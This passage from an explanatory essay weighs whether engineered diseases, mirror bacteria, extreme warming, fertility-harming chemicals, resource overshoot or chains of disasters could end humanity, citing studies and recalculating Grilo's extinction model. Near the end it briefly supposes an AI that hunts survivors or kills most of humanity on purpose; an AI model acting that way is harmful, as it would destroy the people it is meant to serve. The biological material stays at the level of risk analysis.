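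The disease would also have to kill nearly everyone who caught it. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that it would need to overcome rare genetic resistance, medical treatment and the isolation of remote groups. Evolution may also make such a disease less likely, because a germ that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. This is only a tendency, since if a germ spreads before people feel ill, killing them later does little to slow it.

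History gives some support to this reasoning. After Europeans reached the Americas, new diseases, together with war and forced labour, may have killed about 90% of the inhabitants in little more than a century, but millions survived. Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) found that infectious disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of the 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500.

Amphibians are a worrying exception. Scheele and colleagues (2019) linked one fungal disease to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which were probably extinct. The fungus infects many species and can persist in some without killing them, so it doesn't die out when one of its hosts becomes rare. A disease that lived only in humans would have no other species to persist in.

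### What engineering might change

Natural selection favours germs that spread, and does not tend to produce one that kills every host. Someone designing a disease could aim for a combination of properties that evolution is unlikely to produce.

It is much less clear how far anyone could go. A change that makes a germ deadlier may also make it spread less easily. A designer would struggle to find out whether a disease worked in a real population without releasing it, and once released it would keep evolving, perhaps into something milder. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, and no public evidence shows that it produced anything capable of killing everyone. But it wasn't trying to, since a government usually wants a weapon that spares its own people, and biologists' tools have improved greatly since then.

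Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents in three ways, and their results ranged from a few in a million to a few per cent per century. That range is so wide that the risk is close to unknown. They still concluded that spending on prevention was worthwhile, because so many lives would be lost in an extinction that even a very small reduction in the risk would be valuable.

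*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw, Sunil and Esvelt, 2023) describes two kinds of pandemic that would require different defences. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a deadly disease spreads so fast that essential workers fall ill or stay at home out of fear. Food, water and electricity supplies then fail, and people who never caught the disease die too. In a "stealth" pandemic, the disease spreads with few or no early symptoms, so a large part of the population is already infected by the time doctors notice it.

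A wildfire pandemic would be easy to detect, and remote communities would have a strong reason to close their borders. The main defence would be to give essential workers good masks and clean indoor air so that they could keep working. A stealth pandemic is more worrying as an extinction risk, because an island can't close its port against a disease nobody knows about. Routine genetic testing of sewage or samples from travellers might give an earlier warning. A stealth disease would still miss people who had no visitors while it spread unnoticed, and some of those infected would probably survive.

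### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from one form and their DNA from the other. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

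Living things recognise one another's molecules partly by shape, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to detect much of a mirror bacterium or to attack it effectively. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and other microbes might not be able to digest it. It could therefore multiply in soil and water, and the scientists warned that it might cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

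If they are right, several of the usual limits on a pandemic would be much weaker. The bacteria wouldn't need people to carry them, so an isolated village could catch the disease from its own soil. The bacteria also wouldn't die out when their human hosts did. Rare genetic resistance might not help, because the problem would affect parts of the immune system that almost everyone shares. The damage to crops and wild plants could cause a famine that, unlike one caused by a nuclear winter, had no obvious end.

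A mirror bacterium might, however, grow poorly, because much of the food in the environment has the wrong form for it. The scientists concluded that there were probably enough nutrients without a left- or right-handed form to support it. Nobody can test the whole argument without making a mirror bacterium, so it rests on experiments with separate molecules and on what biologists know about ordinary infections.

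In 2024 the group thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and require large investments and major technical advances. Some of its members had been working towards mirror cells, but the group recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Scientists discussed the question again at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. Much of the disagreement is about how early to stop the research. Banning complete mirror cells would do little harm, because few people have a use for them, but banning every step towards them could hold back useful research on medicines.

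### The physical limit and the technical one

The main obstacles to extinction by nuclear war are physical. The explosions destroy only the places they hit, fallout weakens with time and distance, and smoke eventually clears. More warheads would make a war worse, but not in proportion. The National Academies note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, since soot can't block light that other soot has already blocked. Even a war fought with ten times as many weapons could leave people alive on the coasts of the Southern Hemisphere.

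Some obstacles to killing everyone with a disease are physical, while others may only reflect what biologists can do today. Distance protects people from a germ that needs a human carrier, however well the germ is designed. But no known law of nature prevents a disease from being both highly contagious and almost always fatal, and a mirror bacterium might overcome distance as well. Better technology could therefore do more to make a biological weapon capable of causing extinction on its own than it could for a nuclear weapon. It could also do more to defend against a biological weapon, because vaccines, clean air and early detection can stop a disease after its release, whereas nobody knows how to remove 150 million tonnes of soot from the atmosphere.

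## Whether climate change, pollution or resource exhaustion could kill everyone

People could not wait out global warming the way survivors of a nuclear war could wait about ten years for the smoke to clear. Much of the carbon dioxide that people release stays in the air for centuries or longer, and some industrial chemicals hardly break down at all. But slow dangers also give people decades to adapt, move or stop the cause. To cause extinction alone, one of them would have to keep killing people or preventing births until nobody was left.

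### How hot the world could get

Human activity had warmed the world by 1.37°C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), and warming will probably pass 1.5°C in about four years. The United Nations Environment Programme expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming at 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, and at 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have made.

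These projections depend on future emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them. The usual measure of the response is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, is 3°C. It considers 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely. Each further doubling adds roughly the same amount, so for a sensitivity *S* and a concentration *C* in parts per million (ppm),

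eventual warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

where 280 ppm is the level before industry. If *S* is 3°C, the world would eventually warm by 3°C at 560 ppm and by 6°C at 1,120 ppm. If *S* is 5°C, 1,120 ppm would mean 10°C.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) stresses the upper end and gives an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's ranges. If two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.5 and 4°C, and the rest is split equally on either side, only about 17% lies above 4°C. The chance of more than 4.5°C must then be smaller than that, though even 5% would be uncomfortably high.

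The record heat of 2023 and 2024 made some people wonder whether the climate was more sensitive than scientists had thought. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues used recent data to estimate how much the planet would have warmed by the time a steady rise had doubled the carbon dioxide in the air, before the oceans had finished warming. They found about 1.8°C, which matches the IPCC's estimate and puts future warming in the low to middle part of the models' range. Other estimates, which also use the amount of heat the planet is absorbing, range from 1.9 to 2.6°C, so scientists can't yet rule out the most sensitive models.

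The outlook for emissions has improved more clearly. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* reports that the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment leave out the old high-emissions pathways, which cheaper renewable energy and climate policies have made implausible. This lowers the chance of extreme warming but doesn't remove it, because thawing permafrost and dying forests could also release greenhouse gases.

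### If the clouds broke up

The most extreme warming that Kemp and colleagues discuss involves stratocumulus clouds. These low, flat clouds cover about a fifth of the tropical oceans and reflect 30 to 60% of the sunlight that reaches them. Their tops lose heat to the sky, and the cooled air sinks. This stirring brings up moisture from the sea, which keeps the clouds going. More greenhouse gas above the clouds sends more heat back down, so the tops cool less and the stirring weakens.

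In a detailed simulation of one patch of ocean, stratocumulus clouds lasted until carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 ppm, but had broken up at 1,300 ppm. The sea then warmed and more water evaporated, and the extra water vapour trapped still more heat. Stratocumulus clouds keep out about 100 watts per square metre more than the scattered clouds that replaced them. The subtropical ones cover 6.5% of the Earth's surface, so losing them would add 6.5 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. If each of those watts warms the world by 1.2°C, the total warming would be about 8°C.

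That would add to the ordinary warming from 1,300 ppm, which is 6.6°C at the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, for a total of nearly 15°C. The total may be too high, because the figure of 1.2°C per watt comes from the more sensitive climate models. At the IPCC's best estimate, losing the clouds would add about 5°C.

The threshold is uncertain because the simulations only approximated the movement of air over a wider area. When the sinking air above the clouds weakened as the world warmed, the clouds broke up at 1,400 or 2,200 ppm, depending on how much it weakened. The air now contains about 430 ppm of carbon dioxide, and at the recent rise of roughly 3 ppm a year it would take almost 300 years to reach 1,300 ppm. Other greenhouse gases also count towards the threshold, so it would be reached sooner. The clouds could be very hard to restore, because in the main simulation they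 did not return until carbon dioxide fell below 300 ppm, a level last seen more than a century ago.

### Whether anywhere would stay habitable

Heat kills even healthy people when the air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools them. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that some regions would start to reach this point at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 or 12°C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. Later experiments suggest that the body's limit is lower than they assumed, so the danger would start at less warming.

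Even so, much of Siberia, northern Canada, Patagonia and the world's high mountains would probably stay below the limit. If those places could support only 0.1% of today's population, about 8 million people would survive. The Earth has also been this hot before. About 50 million years ago, it was more than 10°C warmer than in recent centuries, the Arctic was frost-free, and mammals, including early primates, thrived. Modern warming is much faster, which is very bad for wild species that can't move or evolve in time, but people can move their crops and build shelters.

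A runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate as they may once have done on Venus, would be enough to kill everyone. The IPCC reported in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of starting one. Kemp (2023) notes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that some newer cloud models leave a little room for doubt, but these models are simple and rely on many assumptions.

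In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that even 15°C of warming would not make most farming regions too hot for crops, and he found it hard to see how warming could directly cause civilisation to collapse.

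Kemp objects that Ord and MacAskill both replaced a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether large-scale farming would become impossible. Neither question covers what people might do to one another on a hotter planet. Kemp also calls Ord's figure largely baseless, because even the best forecasters do poorly on events more than a year away.

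He is right that habitability doesn't settle the total risk, but it is very close to the right test of whether warming alone would be enough to cause extinction. If large areas stay cool enough to live and farm in, heat can't kill everyone unless something else stops people from reaching those areas or surviving there. MacAskill's claim about crops is weaker than the claim about survival, since a crop can fail at temperatures well below those that kill the plant. But human survival doesn't require most farming regions to stay productive.

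### What *Climate Endgame* adds

Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of collapse or extinction from climate change "dangerously underexplored". According to Kemp's chapter, more than 60% of IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than 10% of mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports were about warming that high.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes but think scientists and the public already overemphasize them. They point out that studies rely heavily on the old high-emissions pathway. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argue that the risks are plausible and neglected. Both complaints have some merit, because many studies have assumed very high emissions but few have followed the consequences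 as far as mass deaths.

Some consequences of warming would be very serious. In the four regions that grow most of the maize on the world market, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Much of the world's maize feeds animals, so losing a tenth of it would not necessarily cut human food by a tenth, but poor importing countries would have trouble paying for what remained. By about 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29°C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

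These figures are much stronger evidence for a catastrophe than for extinction. Kemp and colleagues define an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk. Climate change could meet that definition without being enough to end the species, and they don't claim that it would be enough. The definition explains much of their disagreement with Ord and MacAskill. The two sides still disagree about how far warming would raise the chance of wars, epidemics and failed states, and about how well people would recover from another disaster in a hotter world.

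Kemp illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO starts to cool the planet with reflective particles, which increases international tension. A nuclear war breaks out and stops the spraying. A few billion people survive the nuclear winter, then face 4.5°C of warming within decades, along with depleted fisheries, new diseases and an altered smallpox virus that escaped from an abandoned laboratory. The last human, a Māori woman, dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

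Warming contributes at several points in the story, but extinction also requires a war, an interrupted technology and a laboratory accident. Kemp draws a similar conclusion, writing that no single hazard is an existential risk and that a more equal and cooperative society might have survived the same conditions. The story also gives little detail about the hardest part, the deaths of the last few million people.

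### Chemicals and fertility

Pollution kills millions of people a year. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels killed 10.2 million people in 2012. But about 140 million babies were born that year, so the population kept growing. A pollutant that prevented births could be more dangerous to the species, because it could shrink the population without making anyone noticeably ill.

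In *Count Down* (2021), written with Stacey Colino, the American epidemiologist Shanna Swan argues that hormone-disrupting chemicals are already damaging human fertility. They include phthalates, which make plastics soft and can lower testosterone. When pregnant rats eat large doses, their male young may develop abnormal genitals and produce fewer sperm. Swan's research found subtler differences in baby boys whose mothers had more phthalates in their urine during pregnancy.

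Her argument also relies on two large reviews of sperm counts, which she carried out with Hagai Levine and others. The first, in 2017, found that the average count among men in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand fell from 99 million sperm per millilitre in 1973 to 47 million in 2011. The second, in 2022, added more data from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and found a similar fall worldwide that had become faster since 2000.

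Newspapers often reported that sperm counts could reach zero by 2045, a date that comes from extending a straight line. A fall of 52 million in 38 years is about 1.4 million a year, so the remaining 47 million would last about 34 years. But if the count fell by the same percentage each year, it would halve about every 35 years and would still be about 24 million in 2045. Many men with that count can father children, although it may take them longer. Neither projection is a good forecast, because nobody knows whether the cause will continue.

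Some researchers doubt that there has been a general decline in sperm counts. Laboratories count sperm under a microscope, and their methods and training have changed since the 1970s. Few men agree to give samples, and those who do may be unusual. *The future of sperm* (Boulicault and colleagues, 2021) adds that counts may vary widely without affecting health, so the high average of the 1970s need not be the natural or best level.

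Newer results are mixed. *Sperm concentration remains stable among fertile American men* (Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from about five decades and found no clear fall in concentration. Lassen and colleagues (2024) studied almost 7,000 men who applied to be sperm donors in Denmark. The men's sperm counts did not fall between 2017 and 2022, but the share of sperm that could swim well dropped after 2019. The worldwide decline could be real even if it has not occurred in every group. Its causes would still be uncertain, since obesity and smoking can also lower sperm counts.

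Birth rates have fallen mostly because people have contraception, marry later and want fewer children. Even very low birth rates would take a long time to end the species. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would take about 21 generations, or more than 600 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to 5,000. At South Korea's rate of about 0.8 children per woman, it would take about 15 generations.

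Chemicals that reduce fertility could cause extinction only if they harmed every population for centuries, even as the number of people fell and the industries making the chemicals shrank. A few pollutants might last that long. But some people would probably be less sensitive to them, perhaps for genetic reasons, and would have more children than others. Their descendants would make up a growing share of each generation. Fertility clinics could also help, for as long as they existed, by injecting a single sperm into an egg.

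A chemical that made everyone sterile at once could end the species on its own in about a century, when the youngest people alive had died. No known pollutant comes close to doing this. Swan's evidence is a good reason to test chemicals more carefully before companies sell them, but it gives little support for extinction through pollution.

### Overshoot and *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is the best-known argument that humanity could exhaust what it depends on. The researchers built a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources, and ran it under different assumptions. In the runs where growth continued unchecked, industry and population eventually collapsed.

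In the standard version, industry grows by putting part of its output into new machinery. Companies use the richest ores and easiest fuels first, so each further tonne takes more machinery and energy to extract. Eventually industry can't both extract the resources it needs and replace its worn-out machinery, so output starts to fall. Farms then get less fuel and fertiliser, food and medical care become scarcer, and more people die.

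Delays make the fall in population much worse. Children born in good years grow up and have children of their own after the food supply has stopped growing, and pollution may take decades to do harm. The population therefore keeps growing past the level that the Earth can support. Meanwhile, people may damage soil and water trying to keep up production, which lowers the population that the Earth can support in future.

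Kemp mentions a check of the model against actual events about 30 years after publication, which found a remarkably good fit. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios with more recent data. Of the two that fitted best, one has larger resource supplies than the standard version and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other avoids collapse through new technology. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted World3 to match recent data and again found overshoot and collapse, beginning in the coming decade.

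The good fit so far is weak evidence of a collapse. Most of the scenarios show growth until about now, so they resemble one another for most of the period researchers can check. Adjusting the numbers also leaves the model's basic equations in place, and these make collapse likely unless something changes. Critics reply that higher prices lead people to use less of a scarce material, recycle it or find a substitute. Kemp thinks the debate may be impossible to settle, since no evidence can rule out a future invention. That seems too pessimistic, because if industrial output per person is still rising in 2045, the scenarios that predict an early collapse will have been wrong.

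Even in runs of the World3 model that end in collapse, billions of people are still alive in 2100. Scarcity tends to ease as a population falls, because each survivor has more land, water and fish. Survivors could also reuse the metal in empty cities. If farming lost nine-tenths of its output, the remaining tenth could still feed roughly 800 million people. Running out of oil or copper might end industrial society, but humans lived without either for most of their history.

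Animals sometimes die out after outgrowing their food supply. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. By 1966 only 42 were left, almost all of them female, and the herd later died out. A falling population therefore does not always leave enough food for the survivors. But the reindeer lived on one small island, depended heavily on one slow-growing food and died during an exceptionally harsh winter. Humans eat thousands of species and live on every continent, so the same thing would have to happen in many places for humans to die out.

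### Losing other species

People also depend on other species to pollinate crops, keep soil fertile and control pests. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) reviewed the evidence that losing these species could threaten humanity's survival, and found that researchers were increasingly sceptical. They thought civilisation would survive unless something very unlikely happened, such as the loss of 90% of all species. They were more worried about climate change, fresh water and ocean acidity, where feedbacks and long delays could take people by surprise.

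Pollination is one example of why they were sceptical. About three-quarters of the main types of food crop benefit from animal pollinators, but wheat, rice and maize don't need them. Losing every pollinator would make diets much less healthy and many foods more expensive, but most of the world's calories would remain.

The main reply is that nobody knows where the thresholds are. An ecosystem can lose species for years with little visible effect and then change abruptly, as when algae take over a coral reef. The Global Challenges Foundation says warm-water reefs have already passed their tipping point. Kemp cites evidence that larger, more complex ecosystems may collapse faster than smaller ones. He also cites a study that found 5.2°C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction. Ord also regards environmental damage as a source of dangers nobody has identified yet.

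This uncertainty is a good reason not to put the risk at zero. But a mass extinction can kill three-quarters of species, and humans would be among the most likely to survive one because they can grow food from a handful of hardy plants. Crossing an ecological threshold could cause human extinction by itself only if it destroyed nearly all of those plants, and the other foods people could turn to, on every continent.

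## Whether a collapse, or several disasters together, would leave no survivors

Nuclear war and climate change would each probably leave people alive somewhere. A combination of dangers would cause extinction only if later disasters killed those survivors too, or if the survivors failed to feed themselves and raise children without civilisation.

Few people have studied this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and governments gain little by preparing for a world with hardly anyone left in it. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) wrote one of the most detailed studies, which examines how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do the most good they can.

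### Multiplying the losses

Suppose that *n* disasters strike one after another, and that each leaves alive a fraction *s* of the people who were still living when it began. If the population doesn't grow in between,

survivors = starting population × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

To reduce 8.2 billion people to 5,000, the fractions must multiply to about 6 in 10 million. If all the disasters are equally deadly, each must leave a fraction (5,000 / 8.2 billion)^(1/*n*):

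| Number of disasters | Share of the remaining people each must kill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.92% |
| 3 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 51% |

This helps the case for combined risks, because a disaster that kills 76% of people is much easier to imagine than one that kills 99.99994%. The largest nuclear war in the 2022 famine study would kill about 84%. But nine more disasters of similar size would have to follow to reduce the population to 5,000. If each disaster killed only a fifth of people, as the Black Death did, it would take 65 in a row.

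The disasters would also have to come close together. A population that grows by 1% a year recovers from a 76% loss in about 140 years. But survivors without modern medicine might grow in number much more slowly. At 0.1% a year, which is faster than the world managed for most of history, the same recovery would take about 1,400 years, so a second disaster several centuries after the first could still hit a reduced population.

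### Why the losses would not be independent

The formula is misleading if the same people tend to survive every disaster. For example, suppose 820,000 people, one in 10,000, live in remote places and grow their own food, and each of three disasters kills 10% of them and 99% of everyone else. About 606,000 people would survive all three, nearly all of them from the remote places. Applying the first disaster's average death rate, about 99%, three times would give only about 8,400 survivors.

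The error can also go the other way. Three disasters that each killed 90% of the people still alive would leave 8.2 million. But if the first destroyed the survivors' hospitals and food stores, the second might kill 99% of them, and the third might strike people so weak that it killed 99.9%. That would leave 8,200 people, a thousand times fewer.

Which error is larger depends on where people could find refuge from each disaster. New Zealand would be one of the better places to live through a nuclear winter, and as an island country it could close its borders to a disease, so the same people might survive both. Extinction would be more likely if the safest places in one disaster were the most exposed in the next. For example, refugees fleeing famine in a nuclear winter might bring the disease to New Zealand.

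An earlier disaster can also make a later one less deadly. An epidemic spreads less easily when there are few people and no flights, and a war that uses up most of the world's missiles leaves fewer for the next one.

### How few people could recover

A minimum viable population is what biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of surviving. Its size depends on how long the population has to last and which dangers the estimate includes. Published figures for humans range from 22 to tens of thousands.

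Genetics is one reason a small group can fail. Its members must soon have children with relatives, which makes inherited diseases more common, and useful genes disappear by chance. Biologists estimate how fast this happens from the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is usually smaller than the number of individuals because some have no offspring and others have many. In each generation, a population loses about 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its genetic variation, which is 1% if *N*ₑ is 50 and 0.1% if it is 500.

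These two sizes make up the "50/500 rule", which Franklin proposed in 1980. An *N*ₑ of 50 should be enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 should be enough to preserve a species' ability to adapt in the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters in Wales and England, describes a continuing dispute over whether to double both numbers.

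A group below these sizes may still recover. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who number about 10 million and descend from a population of roughly 350 that lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

Research on space travel provides some estimates of how many people an isolated group needs to survive. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a nearby star on a ship for up to 500 people. They first fixed the average at two children per woman. A crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years, because two children per woman don't make up for people who die young or can't have children. When the rules allowed more births whenever numbers fell, 98 people were enough to succeed in every run, even though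 a disaster killed 30% of the crew in the year 2500. But 25 couples failed in about half the runs if the rules banned all inbreeding.

The birth rate therefore mattered more than the size of the crew. Survivors on a ruined Earth would have no one to manage their births and no guaranteed food, so 98 of them would probably be too few.

Skills also limit how small a group of survivors can be. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the hours of work a Mars colony would need with the hours its people could provide. If a job would take one person *r* hours a year, each of *n* people sharing it would spend *r*/*n*^α hours, where α is larger for things that are easier to share, such as a building. By this calculation, 110 people are enough to do all the work in the time available. On Earth, survivors wouldn't have to manufacture their air, so they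 could probably manage with fewer. But a small group can lose a vital skill when one person dies, and Salotti also warns of fights, accidents and lost motivation.

The extreme figures need more caution. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites the simulation that found 22 people enough for a Mars colony, but the simulation covered only 28 years and counted a colony of ten as a success. At the high end, *Mars Colonization* cites Impey's estimate that a colony beyond Earth needs at least 5,000 people to survive long term.

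Rodriguez uses a minimum of 100 to 1,000 survivors, with enough people of each sex. That seems reasonable for a group with good land and some luck, though the upper end is much safer. Survivors also have to be able to meet, so 500 people in one valley might have a better chance than 5,000 scattered across the world in groups of ten.

### Three versions of collapse

By collapse, Rodriguez means that nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stop working for more than six months. She considers three starting points:

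| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | 1 to 10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | 10 to 30% |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without the other damage.

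Her first reason for optimism is that survivors would have time to learn, because they would inherit food, tools, clothes, medicine and books from the dead. If billions survived, these supplies would last a few months to a year, and she expects violent competition for them. A few hundred million people might live on them for up to a decade. In principle, 800,000 people would have enough of even the scarcest goods for 50 years, although much of the food would spoil long before then.

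The second reason is that many people already know how to live without industry. Between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez assumes that if 4 billion people survived a collapse, more than 50 million of them would still have the skills and resources to feed themselves.

Everyone else would have a lot to learn. In the 1840s, more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt seals or find drinkable ice, even though Inuit lived in the same region. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge such expeditions lacked and found nearly all of it. Catching a seal is much harder than reading how to do it, but most survivors would live in less harsh places and have knives, matches and fishing rods.

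Her third reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are *G* groups and each independently has a chance *q* of dying out,

chance that all die out = *q*^*G*

With 800 groups of 1,000 people and a 99% chance that each fails, the chance that all of them fail is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it is 45%. She thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large, and if each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all 80 fail drops to about 1 in 5,000.

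But this depends heavily on the groups surviving or dying independently of one another, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as worldwide crop failures that outlast everyone's food. The chance of extinction is then at least 5%, even with a million groups. Extinction through collapse is therefore most plausible if the cause reaches everyone and lasts. Droughts, feuds and outbreaks might destroy most groups but would be unlikely to destroy all of them. An AI that hunted survivors could also be a common threat to every group.

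Very small groups would also need to find one another. Rodriguez estimates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly in groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring people together, although oceans, mountains and possibly fear of infection would keep them apart. She expects cars to help for the first five or ten years, but one reader replied that petrol goes bad in three to six months. Even so, it is hard to believe that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

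Other readers thought she had been too gloomy. One argued that a disease which killed half of humanity wouldn't stop industry at all, because the survivors could keep the best half of the farms and power stations running. This reader also noted that her food estimates left out farm animals, including about a billion cattle. But another reader feared that essential workers would stay at home and that cooperation might break down beyond groups of about 100. Desperate people might then hunt edible animals to extinction, so the land would support fewer foragers than in prehistory.

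Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only a few hours on most of the questions, and about one hour on whether scattered groups would meet. Her percentages deserve little weight, but her main argument doesn't rely on them. Killing every group among hundreds of millions of survivors would take an extraordinary run of failures, far more than killing every group among 10,000.

### A model of deaths and damage

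Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, turned these judgements into a model. For each cause, such as nuclear war, it uses predictions from the forecasting website Metaculus of the chance that the cause will kill more than 10% or more than 95% of humanity this century. It then adds up three bands of deaths (below 10%, 10 to 95%, and above 95%) and three levels of damage:

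P(extinction) = sum of P(band) × P(damage) × P(extinction given that band and damage)

The last term comes mostly from Rodriguez's estimates. Grilo joined them with straight lines and assumed that every death rate within a band was equally likely. He guessed the chances of damage himself. For example, he assumed that an engineered disease would do no damage to infrastructure or climate, and that a nuclear war would always damage at least one of them.

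The published figures for the highest band don't follow from these assumptions. Without other damage, Grilo's line stays below 0.2% until 99.99% of people have died. That stretch covers 99.8% of the band, so the average can't be anywhere near the 25% he gives. Averaging as he describes produces much lower numbers:

| Damage besides the deaths | Chance of extinction if 10–95% die | If more than 95% die, as published | If more than 95% die, recalculated |
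|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Infrastructure or climate | 0.3% | 37% | 1.7% |
| Both | 2% | 55% | 14% |

The chance of extinction this century falls from 0.22% to about 0.006% for engineered diseases, from 2.8% to about 0.4% for AI, and from 0.3% to about 0.16% for nuclear war. About a third of the remaining nuclear war risk comes from the band below 10%, where the model counts futures with no nuclear war as if one had happened.

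The recalculated figures could easily be too low, because the model wrongly treats all death rates within a band as equally likely. This implies that a disaster that killed more than 95% of people would have only a 0.2% chance of killing more than 99.99%. That might be reasonable for a nuclear winter, but an AI able to kill 95% of humanity on purpose could probably kill many of the rest.

Grilo also acknowledges that the Metaculus forecasts contradict each other, giving a 7.2% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people but only a 4.2% chance that anything would. The model is still useful for showing how wrecked infrastructure and a colder climate might turn a survivable loss into extinction. In its recalculated figures, a population loss above 95% is about 60 times as likely to end in extinction if it comes with both kinds of damage. This gives some support to the view that combinations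 matter, but the factor of 60 is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it.

### What people have survived

Since 1500, eleven wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, according to Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. Many had several causes. Hunger and disease, for instance, caused many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion. Disasters also combined earlier, in the 1300s, when the Black Death struck people already weakened by famine.

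Disasters with ten times the death rate were about a tenth as common. If that pattern continued far beyond the data, a disaster that killed 76% of humanity would happen about once in 3,800 years, and ten of them would take about 38,000 years, leaving people plenty of time to recover in between. But the record can't settle the matter, because it contains no large nuclear war, engineered pandemic or misaligned superintelligence.

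The closest historical case to a combined catastrophe is the loss after 1492 of about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which had been perhaps 60 million. Disease, war, forced labour and hunger each made the others worse, as the theory of combined risks predicts. Some peoples disappeared altogether, but reducing 60 million people to 6,000 would have taken four successive losses of 90%.

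This evidence could make survival look either easier or harder than it would be after a worldwide disaster. The survivors still had a normal climate and fertile land, which people might not have after a nuclear war. But colonists took much of that land, and survivors of a worldwide disaster would face no such outsiders.

Steinhardt's analysis lists a 97% fall in the human population, possibly caused by the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Newer evidence makes this unlikely. Yost and colleagues (2018) found little sign of a volcanic winter in sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa. If the fall did happen, people with stone tools recovered from it. If it didn't, Toba is evidence that even an enormous eruption is unlikely to bring humanity close to extinction, but it is little guide to how a very small population recovers.

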